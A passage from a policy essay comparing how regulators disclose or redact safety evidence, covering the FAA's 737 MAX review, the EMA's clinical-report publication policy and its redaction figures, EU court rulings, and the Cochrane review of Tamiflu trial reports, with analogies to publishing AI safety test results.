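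The summary also describes simulator tests with four airline crews. Boeing prepared seven scenarios, such as a sensor breaking off during take-off, and gave each crew at least four of them. If every crew had flown only four, about two crews on average would have faced each scenario. The section on these tests does not say how quickly the crews reacted or what mistakes they made. The FAA used the sessions to check Boeing's analysis of pilot behaviour, not to estimate a failure rate, so the small number of crews was not necessarily a flaw. But having so few crews made the analysis more important, and the public could not read it.

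The summary names three standard kinds of safety analysis. It says the FAA concluded that no failure of the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, required exceptional skill or an immediate response from the pilots, and that the agency found no other single fault that could cause a catastrophe. A reader would have to take both conclusions on trust. Boeing had done most of the work behind them. FAA staff spent about 50 hours on their own flight or simulator tests and analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests.

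Even the FAA could not check one result by flying the aircraft. Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, where a stall could occur only in conditions too dangerous for a flight test, so the agency relied on an analysis. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists a document whose title matches this subject, but readers cannot judge the analysis from a title alone.

### What the experts could not check

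In November 2020 FlyersRights (2020) said it had sworn statements from ten aviation experts, including Michael Neely, who worked for Boeing from 1995 to 2016. Kollar-Kotelly cites six of the experts, who said it was "impossible" to express any view on the aircraft's safety without the withheld documents. She replied that the documents' importance to outside reviewers did not affect whether FOIA required their release.

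The experts were supporting one side in a lawsuit, and "impossible" was probably too strong. Gregory Travis, a software expert and pilot who advised FlyersRights, complained in Fierce Electronics' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA* that nobody had explained what would happen if the revised MCAS failed. But according to the public summary, a warning light would come on, pilots would have a checklist to follow, and FAA pilots flew tests to confirm that the aircraft could continue and land safely after MCAS had failed completely.

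But Travis could not examine the results of those tests or find out which conditions they had covered. The experts' complaint is convincing as a claim that they could not verify the FAA's conclusion, but less so as a claim that they had no evidence at all.

The three measures are fairly consistent for the Boeing file. Of the 102 documents the court accounted for, the FAA withheld 36% completely and redacted more than staff names in another 37%. The rulings do not include the share of the 9,443 pages that this removed, but the later batches were almost entirely redacted, which suggests that the FAA removed most of the technical content. The acceptance rate was also high, because the FAA upheld the "vast majority" of Boeing's objections and the courts upheld everything that remained.

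The public version fails the same-conclusion test because independent engineers could not reach their own verdict from it. This does not mean that the aircraft was unsafe. Foreign aviation authorities had access to the same Boeing data as the FAA, and a joint board with American, Canadian, Brazilian and European members judged the changes suitable for operation. These were valuable checks on the FAA, but the public had to trust the reviewers too.

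After a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, FlyersRights had a similar experience when it requested Boeing's plan for improving quality control. According to FlyersRights, the FAA withheld over 100 pages, redacted 99% of three more, and released only a summary that Boeing had already posted on its website.

### When a company invents its own proof

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough to use. The Boeing ruling suggests that most of a safety case can remain secret if the company develops its own methods. An agency may be able to withhold the tests, the regulator's comments on them and the table of contents if it persuades a court that each would reveal the method. A company that used a published test would have less to keep secret, because the procedure would already be public.

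This is a particular problem for AI because developers often design their own tests, and few of these have had time to become common standards. If a federal agency collected a developer's safety case, the developer could argue that even a list of its tests would reveal its approach. If an official commented that none of the 400 tests tried splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps, that comment could be exempt from disclosure for the same reason. The public might then see the developer's conclusion without the evidence for it or the regulator's main criticism.

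Even Travis accepted that companies might resist regulation if everything they told a regulator became public, and he called for a middle ground. An AI regulator could announce in advance that it will publish test and failure counts, and collect them on a separate form. That would make it much harder to claim that the numbers can't be separated from secret text. The regulator could also require at least some tests with published methods, although developers might train their models to do well on those.

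A regulator could also write its own account, as the FAA did. Its summary gave exact sensor thresholds and test scenarios without reproducing Boeing's documents, which suggests that officials can disclose more than a redacted file would contain. But the public has to trust the regulator to choose the right facts, and the FAA had approved the original 737 MAX after Boeing misled it about MCAS.

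## Trial reports published by the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the trial reports that drug companies wrote for it, and it rules on every commercial redaction before releasing a report. By contrast, the FAA described the 737 MAX review in its own words and withheld most of Boeing's documents.

EMA adopted this approach, called Policy 0070, in October 2014 and published the first reports two years later. It applies to medicines that companies want to sell across the EU under a single authorisation. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists what the agency releases: the company's critical overview of the trial evidence, a longer factual summary, and the clinical study reports. Each study report comes with its protocol (the plan for the trial), a blank copy of the form for recording a patient's data, and a description of the statistical methods. EMA publishes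 these documents whether or not it recommends the medicine, so a company can't keep a bad trial off the site by withdrawing its application.

### How a company asks for a redaction

A company that wants to redact a passage highlights it in the report and enters it in a table, normally word for word, with the page number and its reasons. EMA staff therefore read the text of each proposed redaction, which American judges seldom do in FOIA cases. The company must also confirm that it searched public sources and did not find the information there.

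EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* requires a company that wants to hide a laboratory test to identify which part is confidential and explain how publishing that part would harm the company. EMA does not accept as a reason that the company spent a lot of money on the test, that the results have not appeared in a journal, or that readers might get a "misleading image of the safety profile of the product".

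When EMA rejects a claim, it gives the company one or more of five codes. The last column below shows how often EMA used each code in the policy's first year.

| Code | Reason for rejection | What it covers | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Already public | Facts on company or regulators' websites, in trial registries or in the scientific literature | 172 |
| 02 | Common knowledge | Choices that follow textbooks or official guidelines, even if the exact wording is not public | 61 |
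| 03 | Public interest | Information that readers need to judge how the company ran the trial, whether the findings are reliable, or how safe and effective the medicine is | 57 |
| 04 | Insufficient justification | Reasons too vague to show how disclosure would harm the company | 216 |
| 05 | Irrelevant justification | Reasons that do not match the text the company wants to remove | 50 |

Code 03 protects safety evidence most directly. EMA's examples include adverse reactions, case narratives, protocols, statistical methods and exploratory endpoints. Sarepta would probably have lost most of its confidentiality claims under these rules, since the FDA withheld the same kind of information from Charles Seife.

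The company then prepares a final version, marking each commercial redaction with a black box with a red "CCI" label and each removal of personal data with a pale blue box. EMA must check this version too. In the first year, the final package was not fit to publish in 35% of procedures, and one of the faults was that companies had not correctly applied EMA's rulings on commercial claims.

A company that disagrees with an EMA ruling on redactions can ask the EU's General Court to suspend it. Until the court decides on that request, EMA publishes the report with the disputed redactions in place. Whether or not the company goes to court, EMA does not publish its ruling or the company's justifications, according to its *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025). Outsiders can therefore count the redactions in a published report but not the confidentiality claims that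 EMA rejected.

### The first year's figures

The best evidence on those claims is EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). In the year it covers, the agency published reports from 54 applications for new medicines or new uses of existing ones. The reports came to 3,279 documents and 1,308,244 pages.

| Unit | Published | With a commercial claim | With a claim accepted | Acceptance rate |
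|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 54 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 | 33% |
| Individual claims | | 454 | 109 | 24% |

EMA emphasises the bottom row, where it rejected 345 of 454 claims (76%). But the acceptance rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by claim or by procedure. EMA accepted at least one claim in 68% of the 28 procedures in which a company made any. By that measure, it looks only slightly stricter than the EPA, which approved at least some claims in 72% of its chemical cases.

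The 454 claims also include repeats, because EMA counts a claim once per document. A company that wanted to hide the same recipe in ten reports made ten claims, so a few companies with many repetitive documents could have had a large effect on the 76%.

The share of text removed is less ambiguous. Commercial redactions affected 134 pages, or about 0.01% of the total. The true share of text was probably smaller, because EMA discourages companies from blacking out whole pages. Even in the 48 documents with an accepted claim, redactions affected only about 0.7% of pages, assuming those documents were of average length.

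Companies made weak confidentiality claims even when they knew EMA would check them. EMA often gave several rejection codes for one claim, so the codes in the table add up to 556. It found the justification too weak for 63% of the rejected claims, and half of the rejected claims covered information that was already public. At least 38% of everything the companies called confidential was therefore information a competitor could have looked up. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check redactions, so a developer could redact such facts from its report and no official would compare them with its website.

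Some of the 216 claims that failed because of weak justification may still have covered real secrets. EMA makes the company bear the consequences of a poor explanation, whereas the FDA largely took Sarepta's word that disclosure would cause harm.

### What the agency let companies hide

Most of the 109 accepted claims concerned things that a competitor could copy or act on. The largest group, with 39 claims, covered the product's composition, nearly always the amounts of its inactive ingredients. Another 24 covered detailed laboratory methods, and 18 covered plans for future development. The rest covered contracts with suppliers (11), manufacturing (6), payments to volunteers (5), the criteria for comparing how different versions of a medicine dissolve (4), and sales exposure by country (2).

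Few of these redactions would stop a reader from judging whether a medicine was safe. EMA normally makes companies publish the names of inactive ingredients, so a patient with an allergy could still find the one to avoid. For laboratory methods, it requires the name, a general description and the validation parameters, which describe how well the method works. A reader may not be able to repeat the test but can get some idea of whether to trust it. The redacted development plans are slightly more worrying. EMA's breakdown of them includes a category called "results", so companies may have withheld a little trial data on uses they had not yet applied for.

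The same approach would work quite well for the AI evaluation in which safeguards failed in 30 of 400 tests. Both numbers describe the product's safety, so they would stay in the report under code 03. The developer could perhaps redact the exact prompts and the details of its scoring method, but it would have to publish the method's name, how it works in general, and how often it scores a dangerous answer as safe.

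EMA reported similar figures for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. *Transparency*, a presentation to drug companies (Quigley, 2023), reports that EMA published reports from 46 procedures in 2022. Companies claimed commercial confidentiality in seven of them, and the agency accepted claims in three. The affected share of pages was again 0.01%.

15% of the Covid-19 procedures involved a commercial claim, compared with 52% in the first year. Companies may have learned which claims would fail. They may also have followed Stephen Bamford's advice in Pink Sheet to leave commercial secrets out of trial reports. Both would lower the claim rate, but the first would benefit the public, while the second might leave it with less information. The Covid-19 procedures were also unusual because much about the products was already public and many procedures concerned updates to the same few vaccines.

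### Half the procedures lost their case narratives

The 0.01% covers only commercial redactions. Companies also have to anonymise their reports, and in the first year anonymisation removed much more of the evidence about individual patients than commercial redaction did.

A case narrative is the written account of one patient's serious illness or death during a trial. By EMA's count, companies redacted the narratives in full in 27 of the 54 procedures. Another 16 procedures had no narratives, or none with information that could identify a patient, so the 27 make up 71% of the remaining 38. An annex to EMA's report suggests a lower figure of 22, or 58%, because the redaction was heavy but not complete in one of the 27 and applied only to some categories in four others.

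Companies redacted adverse events less heavily, but in 11 procedures they removed them throughout the study reports. In ten other procedures that contained patient identifiers, companies left all adverse events in. Other companies removed adverse events only in certain places, such as the narratives, or only if the event was sensitive. Two drugs with similar side effects could therefore look quite different to a reader, depending on how cautious each company was about privacy.

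Suppose a table lists one case of liver failure among 300 patients and classes it as unrelated to the drug. The narrative might reveal that the patient's liver readings rose two weeks after the first dose, recovered when he stopped taking the drug, and rose again when he restarted. A doctor who read that would doubt the classification, which the table alone gives no reason to question.

Companies had legitimate reasons for caution, because European law protects patients' data and a neighbour might recognise someone from an unusual illness, an age and a hospital. This risk is greatest for rare diseases. In all nine procedures for rare-disease medicines, companies removed all demographic data and medical histories, and in seven they also redacted the narratives in full. Nobody reported a re-identified patient during the year, although one company supplied a file in which the redacted text was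 still readable. A member of the public noticed the next day, and EMA took the documents down within hours.

Most companies did not calculate how much redaction was needed to protect patients' privacy. Of the 43 procedures with identifiable patients, only four used a numerical estimate of the risk that someone could identify a patient, with a limit of 9%. In 34, the company made a qualitative judgement. Redaction was the main technique in 41 of the 43, although companies can often protect patients by altering details instead, for instance by replacing a date with the number of days since treatment began. This takes more work but preserves the order of events, which readers often need to judge whether a drug caused an illness.

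EMA also supervises privacy redactions less strictly than commercial ones. It comments on a company's approach and can ask for changes, but it "does not formally endorse" the result. These redactions have no acceptance rate, and the agency did not report what share of pages they affected. A company would have a better chance of hiding an embarrassing case on privacy grounds than on commercial ones. The first-year figures contain no evidence that any company deliberately did so, and companies also have another reason to black out text, since it takes less work than careful editing.

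EMA has since tightened its guidance. It now tells companies not to remove or fully redact narratives by default, and expects them to leave the names of adverse events in narratives and summary tables. A company that wants to remove a whole narrative must justify the loss of useful data. EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance on the implementation* (2025) adds that companies must use a standard form to describe their methods. These changes are sensible, but we can't tell how far companies have followed them without new figures.

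The public version of a trial report will often pass the same-conclusion test on whether a drug works, since that depends mainly on protocols, statistics and group results. It will often fail the test on whether the drug caused a particular patient's illness if the patient narratives have been removed. For AI, the equivalent of a patient narrative might be an account of how a user planned a crime with a model. A regulator could reject every trade secret claim in that account and still have to redact most of it to protect privacy, because the conversation might identify the user.

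### What never reached the website

Anonymised narratives are the most detailed patient records that Policy 0070 offers. EMA always intended to publish individual patient data in a later phase, which would let researchers rerun a trial's statistics instead of checking the company's tables. It has still not done so more than a decade after adopting the policy. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* reported that the agency's briefing made publication look unlikely any time soon. The missing patient listings and the anonymisation were among the main complaints in EMA's survey of the site's users, although 75% of those who had used the data found it useful.

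The policy also covers only clinical data, so it leaves out reports of individual side effects after a medicine goes on sale and most manufacturing information. A problem like the 1941 contamination at Winthrop's antibiotic plant would appear in the manufacturing files. EMA has made an exception for two Covid-19 vaccines, Comirnaty and Spikevax, and in 2025 it released 209 documents about them, including measurements of leftover DNA.

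The largest gap in the published reports comes from limited time and staff. EMA stopped publishing new reports in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and the pandemic then prolonged the suspension. It resumed publication for Covid-19 medicines in 2020 and for medicines with new active substances in September 2023. Since May 2025 it has also covered all other new medicines, new forms of existing ones and major new uses. Generics, biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs) and hybrid applications, which rely partly on an existing medicine's data, are still excluded. They made up 15 of the 54 procedures in the first year.

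*Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024) reports that the suspension and an earlier backlog had left more than 1,800 procedures unpublished by November 2024. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 5,370 documents published from 92 procedures, about the same as in 2024. At that rate, the backlog would take almost 20 years to clear. EMA proposed to publish the old reports only on request. This would direct its effort to medicines that people care about, but readers would have to suspect a problem before they could see the evidence for it.

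The 0.01% figure excludes the backlog, which kept every page of 1,800 procedures off the website. By comparison, commercial redactions affected 134 pages in the first year. The report on 2025 gives no redaction figures, so the most recent available are the Covid-19 totals for 2022, and nobody outside EMA can check whether the rate has stayed low since the relaunch.

Publication delays would be a greater problem for AI than for medicines. EMA aims to publish trial reports within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion, and its review of redactions can take up to 84 of those days. A patient may take the same medicine for decades, so a four-month wait for the trial report does little harm. An AI developer might have replaced its model by then. A regulator could publish the test results when the model is released and settle disputes over other passages afterwards, provided that the results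 themselves were never in dispute.

### What the courts decided

Before Policy 0070, anyone who wanted a trial report had to request it under Regulation 1049/2001, and companies could sue to stop its release. AbbVie did so in 2013 over reports on Humira, its best-selling drug for arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. A judge temporarily blocked their release. AbbVie dropped the case the following year after EMA accepted some redactions, so the case ended without a ruling on whether trial reports are confidential in general. In 2017 EMA published reports from two later Humira applications under Policy 0070.

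The question came up again when PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health challenged EMA's November 2015 decisions to release reports on their medicines with some passages redacted. *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020) explains that PTC wanted the whole clinical study report for its drug Translarna to be presumed confidential. Translarna treats some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease that Sarepta's eteplirsen also treats. MSD made the same argument about toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

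In a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice in 2019, Advocate General Gerard Hogan supported a general presumption of confidentiality, which would have favoured the companies. The court disagreed and dismissed both appeals in January 2020. The court's press release on the judgments, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), describes two main reasons.

The court held that EMA did not have to apply a general presumption of confidentiality and could examine the reports individually, as it had done. It also found that the companies had not shown a concrete and reasonably foreseeable harm. A company has to tell the agency, before it decides, which passages are sensitive and how someone could misuse them. PTC had not done this, and witness statements that the companies produced after EMA's decisions could not make up for it.

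The companies also argued that publication would interfere with decisions on generic copies while their data was still legally protected from reuse. The court replied that an application for a generic would be a separate procedure, and that EMA had already decided on the original drugs.

Plesner's *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020) describes the judgment as confirming that no general presumption of confidentiality protects clinical and toxicology reports. That is right about what companies can demand, but the court called the presumption "merely an option" for the agency, so it did not forbid agencies to use one. The ruling helps a regulator that wants to publish much more than it helps a journalist whose request a more secretive regulator has refused.

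If the AI Office decided to release the 30 failures and 400 tests, for example, it could cite *PTC* against a developer who offered only general warnings about competition.

### The industry's objections

After the rulings, the drug companies' federation, EFPIA, said it supported responsible sharing of trial data, including data on individual patients, as long as regulators protected privacy and maintained the incentive to invest in research.

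The worry about competitors has some basis. When EMA surveyed users of the website in 2017, 62% of the 131 respondents were connected to the drug industry, and one gave "Competitor review" as a reason for visiting. The survey was voluntary, so the real share may differ, but drug companies also make most of the formal requests for EMA's documents. Publication gives rivals useful information, at least about which trials have failed.

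But a rival's interest doesn't prove that publication harms research overall. EMA wants companies to avoid repeating each other's trials, and a company that learns from a competitor's failed study may spare its own patients a useless treatment. Neither the redaction figures nor the survey can show whether this benefit outweighs any loss of incentive, which is hard to measure.

Companies also complained about the work involved. EFPIA suggested that EMA should review commercial redactions only when someone formally requested the document. This would have saved the agency a lot of effort, since most readers will never care about the exact amount of an inactive ingredient. But in the first year it would also have left up to 345 unjustified redactions in the published reports until someone asked about them, and readers have little reason to ask about a redaction when they can't tell what it covers.

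EU law has since left less room for this argument. The Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, requires companies to publish a study report within 30 days of the decision on a medicine or the withdrawal of the application. According to the law firm Bristows, legislators considered the data in such reports generally not commercially confidential once a medicine is authorised. The regulation covers trials that companies run in the EU under its rules, while Policy 0070 also includes trials from elsewhere. Unlike the policy, the regulation is law, so EMA can't suspend it when short of staff.

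### Health Canada's version

Canada's drug regulator has run a similar scheme since March 2019, according to PHUSE, an association of clinical data specialists. In *EMA*, a presentation on cooperation between the two agencies, Popescu (2024) explains that they publish the same kinds of trial reports, aim for the same 120-day deadline and use the same form to describe anonymisation.

The two agencies have also begun to share the work of checking redactions. Under a pilot scheme, one agency reviews a company's claims of commercial confidentiality and its anonymisation, and both then publish the result. The medicine must be under review by both agencies, with decisions no more than six months apart, and the documents must overlap by more than 70%.

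Sharing a single review with Canada saves staff time, which matters for an agency with a backlog of 1,800 procedures. But if the agencies reviewed reports separately and Canada released a paragraph that EMA had allowed a company to black out, a reader could compare the versions and discover that the redaction was unnecessary. When both agencies publish the same reviewed text, a mistaken redaction appears in both versions, so readers can't detect it by comparing them.

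## The Tamiflu review: what full trial reports changed

A published trial report reveals a problem only if someone reads it closely. The best-known example is the review of oseltamivir, the influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Before EMA adopted Policy 0070, researchers from Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence, spent four years getting the full trial reports. Roche edited the reports before handing them over, but they still contained enough evidence to undermine much of the case for stockpiling the drug.

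### A claim that nobody could check

In 2006 Tom Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues reviewed the published studies and found that oseltamivir reduced complications of influenza and hospital admissions in adults. They were updating this work during the 2009 pandemic when a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote that he couldn't verify some of their data. Belluz recounts in *Tug of war for antiviral drugs data* that Hayashi had noticed the claims about complications and admissions came from a 2003 analysis co-written by Roche employees. It pooled ten trials, eight of which had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

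Governments had relied on the same analysis. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu before the pandemic, and its health department said the drug would cut hospitalisations and save lives. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) traced most, and perhaps all, such official claims to the 2003 paper.

The FDA knew about the same ten trials and disagreed with the favourable view of Tamiflu. It made Roche state on the label that the drug had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited the company for claiming otherwise. But it did not publicly challenge the health department's stronger claims.

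### Four years of requests

Roche offered Cochrane data on condition that the researchers kept all of it confidential and did not disclose that the agreement existed. The researchers refused because they wanted others to be able to check their work. They first changed their conclusions in their December 2009 review, before they had received any trial reports. They left out the trials they couldn't verify, and without those trials they could no longer say whether Tamiflu reduced complications or hospital admissions.

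On the day that review came out, Roche promised full study reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". The reports arrived in stages.

| Date | What the researchers received | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 3,200 pages from Roche on the ten trials | Protocols, full histories of amendments, and all other trials |
| 2011 | Tens of thousands of pages from EMA | Full reports on at least 15 trials, which EMA did not have |
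| 2013 | 77 full reports from Roche, and GlaxoSmithKline's reports on zanamivir (Relenza), a similar drug | Some dates and supporting documents |

Using the partial reports, the team concluded in an interim review published in January 2012 that the available evidence did not support the earlier claims of effectiveness.

Roche gave many reasons for withholding the rest. Doshi and colleagues quote 16 statements from the company, only one of which mentions intellectual property. In others, Roche said another group was already doing a similar analysis, the researchers had all the detail they needed, or some of them lacked objectivity. The researchers also said they found nothing commercially sensitive in the lightly redacted reports from EMA. A rival drug maker might have noticed more, but Roche never explained which parts it considered secret.

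Roche also argued that regulators, not outsiders, should review detailed trial data. This argument was weak, since Roche had not given EMA full reports on at least 15 trials, apparently because the agency hadn't asked for them. Confidential filing with a regulator is a poor substitute for publication if the regulator doesn't request the whole file.

The companies describe the delay differently. Barry Clinch of Roche told Belluz that the request was unprecedented and that the company did not want to act differently from the rest of the industry. Patrick Vallance, GlaxoSmithKline's head of research, said that 15 to 20 people had worked part-time for three years to find old files, and that the contractor the company then hired to redact them misread privacy law and blacked out too much. The Cochrane team complained publicly, and Vallance thought they should have written to the company instead.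 Excessive redaction can be a mistake, as in his account, but readers can't tell from the redacted pages whether it was.

In April 2013 Roche offered reports on all 74 trials it had sponsored. It said it would edit them to protect patients' confidentiality and its "legitimate commercial interests" (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). By September both companies had sent their files on discs, with no confidentiality agreement. The final set of 107 reports included some from EMA, and the researchers made all of them public in April 2014 (CEBM, 2014, *Complete set of 107 full clinical study reports are made available*).

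### How the researchers read the reports

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) set out the method in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They first had to work out which trials existed, because neither company had published a complete list. This took one researcher 20 working days, and Roche's list was still incomplete in 2011.

The team then ignored journal articles and took its trial data from the study reports, so it treated published and unpublished trials the same way. A trial entered the main analysis only if its report was complete enough for someone to replicate the methods and its figures agreed with each other, with regulators' documents and with other versions of the report. Of the 107 reports, the team used those covering 46 trials, 20 of oseltamivir and 26 of zanamivir. One researcher extracted the data and another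 checked it.

Jefferson and colleagues also judged missing information more harshly than usual. If a journal article doesn't explain how a trial assigned patients to the drug or the placebo, reviewers normally rate the risk of bias as unclear, because they assume a fuller document explains it. Jefferson's team had the fuller documents, so they rated the risk as high if the explanation was missing there too. Half of the oseltamivir trials received this rating. In 11 of the 20 trials, the placebo capsule also had a different cap from the oseltamivir capsule, so patients might have guessed which they were taking.

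Counting a missing method against the company may be unfair to a well-run trial from the 1990s with poor paperwork, but it gives companies a reason to leave methods in their reports.

### What they found

| Question about oseltamivir | Earlier view | 2014 review |
|---|---|---|
| Do adults recover faster? | Yes | Yes, in 6.3 days instead of 7 |
| Do fewer patients go to hospital? | Yes | No significant difference |
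| Do fewer adults get pneumonia? | Fewer complications in general | One fewer case per 100 patients, but not in trials with a detailed diagnostic form |
| Can it stop influenza from spreading? | The World Health Organization's pandemic plan assumed so | No data to support this |
| Does it cause nausea and vomiting? | Known side effects | One extra adult with nausea per 28 treated, and one with vomiting per 22 |
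| Does it cause psychiatric problems? | Not a major concern in the early reviews | One extra person affected per 94 taking it for prevention |

The drug still had benefits. Adults felt better 16.8 hours sooner, and otherwise healthy children 29 hours sooner. People who took it preventively were 55% less likely to develop symptomatic influenza.

Patients on Tamiflu had 8% fewer hospital admissions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 43% fewer to 50% more, so the trials neither confirmed a benefit nor ruled one out. This evidence was a poor basis for a stockpile intended to keep people out of hospital.

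The psychiatric evidence is also weak. The confidence interval for the figure of one in 94 runs from one in 36 to one in 1,538. In the two main treatment trials, nine of 447 patients on a double dose had psychiatric problems, compared with one of 448 on the standard dose and three of 439 on placebo. This pattern is a reason to investigate high doses, but it doesn't show that the standard dose is dangerous for people being treated for influenza.

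### Unpublished trials and hidden details

Much of the change arose because whole trials had been kept secret. Roche had never published 60% of the patient data from its main placebo-controlled treatment trials (3,145 of 5,267 patients). This included the largest treatment trial, with more than 1,400 people. Regulators had also paid little attention to that trial. It appears only four times in the FDA documents that the team read, compared with 46 times for a smaller trial that Roche had presented as more important.

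Other findings depended on details that journal articles leave out. One oseltamivir report was 8,545 pages long, while the published article on the same trial was seven. Some articles did not mention serious adverse events that the reports recorded.

Pneumonia is the clearest example. Many trials relied on patients reporting it themselves, without an X-ray or any other confirmation. When Jefferson and colleagues combined 32 studies of both drugs, the risk of pneumonia with treatment was 49% lower in trials without an objective method of diagnosis and 1% higher in trials with one. The apparent benefit therefore depended on how trials diagnosed pneumonia, a detail found in a blank form in an appendix.

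An AI developer's failure count could depend on its scoring method in the same way. A quick automated grader might find 30 dangerous answers in 400 tests, while an expert reading the same answers might find 60. If the developer published the count but redacted the grading instructions as a trade secret, readers wouldn't know how much to trust the count.

The oseltamivir placebo contained dehydrocholic acid and a calcium salt, which can cause stomach and bowel symptoms. If they did so in the trials, the drug's side effects would have looked smaller by comparison. A reader would need the amounts of the inactive ingredients to judge whether the placebo could have made people ill, but EMA often lets companies redact them.

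Records of individual patients also showed that some adverse events had been misclassified. In one prevention trial, a patient taking oseltamivir became severely confused on day 27 and went to hospital. The confusion ended when the patient stopped taking the drug, then returned a few days later, after the patient had resumed it. The study report had misclassified the first episode as "mental impairment". The team found such mistakes by comparing summary tables with the listings for individual patients, and the journal that had published the trial later printed a correction. The error would have stayed hidden if those listings had been blacked out.

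### What the redactions removed

Roche had reserved the right to protect its commercial interests, but Jefferson and colleagues say the redactions in the final reports removed only details that could identify people. They don't say what share of the text was removed. No outside authority ruled on Roche's edits, so there is no acceptance rate either.

The redactions they describe as a problem concerned dates. Some reports gave the month in which the company learned which patients had received the drug, but not the day. GlaxoSmithKline's reports also showed only parts of the dates on which it enrolled patients and amended its plans.

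If a company learned on 3 March who had taken the drug and changed its definition of pneumonia on 20 March, it could have chosen the definition that made the drug look best. A change on 1 March would be much less suspicious. A reader who sees only "March" for both events can't tell which happened first. This was a real concern, because the team found that Roche had changed outcome definitions while trials were running and had amended some protocols after they ended. It is also hard to see how the day a company unblinded a whole trial could identify a patient.

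Most of the remaining gaps came from how the trials were designed and reported, so unredacted reports would not have filled them. No trial defined pneumonia or the other complications, so the researchers concluded that the treatment trials "do not settle the question" of whether the drugs reduce them. The zanamivir trials did not report hospital admissions. The only placebo-controlled trial of oseltamivir in households left the first person to fall ill untreated, so it couldn't show whether treating that person would make them less infectious.

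The edited reports were therefore good enough to test most of the official claims about oseltamivir, and they led to a different conclusion than the published articles did. The edited reports fail the same-conclusion test on narrower questions, such as whether a company changed its definitions after seeing the results.

### Roche's reply and the *Lancet* analysis

Roche rejected the 2014 review. Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* quotes the company as calling the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and warning of serious consequences for public health. Roche also pointed out that public health agencies worldwide still supported the drug.

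In 2015, Dobson and colleagues published a more detailed challenge in *The Lancet*, a meta-analysis of individual patient data from Roche's trials. They agreed that oseltamivir shortened symptoms and caused nausea and vomiting, but found that it also reduced complications and hospital admissions.

One reason for the difference is that the *Lancet* analysis focused on patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, whereas Cochrane included everyone who entered the trials. For example, a trial might compare two groups of 1,000 people with flu-like symptoms, with 600 people in each group having influenza. Without treatment, 10% of people develop a complication, whether or not they have influenza. If the drug halves that risk only for people with influenza, complications fall from 60 to 30 among the infected and from 100 to 70 in the whole group. The same drug would appear to cut complications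 by 50% in an analysis of infected patients and by 30% in an analysis of everyone.

Counting only infected patients makes sense if the drug works by attacking the virus. But doctors often treat patients without testing them, so the result for all trial patients may be a better guide to what happens in practice.

Jefferson and colleagues also objected to counting only infected patients because the trials confirmed infection partly by a rise in antibodies, which oseltamivir seemed to reduce. Patients on the drug were 5% less likely to count as infected, which in the imaginary trial would remove about 30 of the 600. The drug would look better than it was if those 30 were sicker than average, and worse if they were healthier.

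The two teams also counted different outcomes. Dobson and colleagues looked at chest complications that led to antibiotic treatment, while the Cochrane team separated pneumonia cases by how carefully the trials had diagnosed them. An antibiotic prescription is some evidence that a doctor took the illness seriously, but it does not confirm pneumonia.

Outsiders could not settle the dispute from the edited reports, because the oseltamivir reports did not give results by infection status. The Cochrane team did have those results for zanamivir, and found that the drug shortened symptoms by 0.67 days in infected patients and 0.52 days in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To make the same comparison for oseltamivir, outsiders would need the patient-level data that the *Lancet* team had.

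A 2016 article, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found general agreement that oseltamivir shortens symptoms by up to a day in healthy adults and adolescents. It concluded that no randomised trials could settle the drug's effect on severe illness, but that observational studies suggested fewer deaths among severely ill patients. It therefore still recommended stockpiling the drug for severe cases in a pandemic.

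European practice changed less than the Cochrane findings might suggest. Penttinen and Catchpole (2016), in *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, report that European countries generally recommended these drugs for hospital patients with severe or worsening influenza, while only a minority recommended them for high-risk patients outside hospital. The trial reports had weakened the claim that treating ordinary influenza prevents serious illness, but most participants were otherwise healthy, so the reports provided less evidence about people already in hospital.

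### How much of the delay was redaction?

Roche had promised the reports within days but took about 45 months to deliver them. It did not agree to release the full set until April 2013, after 40 months. It then redacted and delivered the reports in about five months, although a typical report for a large trial ran to 2,000 or 3,000 pages. Redaction therefore accounts for only a small part of Roche's delay, and a legal deadline for publishing a redacted version could have saved years. GlaxoSmithKline might have found such a deadline harder to meet because it first had to find its files.

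Governments had bought Tamiflu and used it in a pandemic without an independent review of the full trial reports. Heneghan, Jefferson and Doshi wrote after the 2014 release that the World Health Organization and the American and European disease control agencies had never reviewed those reports.

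## Study 329 and other tests of what redaction hides

A clinical study report draws on case report forms, on which doctors record each patient's progress during the trial. Outsiders rarely see these forms, but researchers have compared about a third of those from Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, with the company's study report and the journal article.

### An article at odds with its own trial

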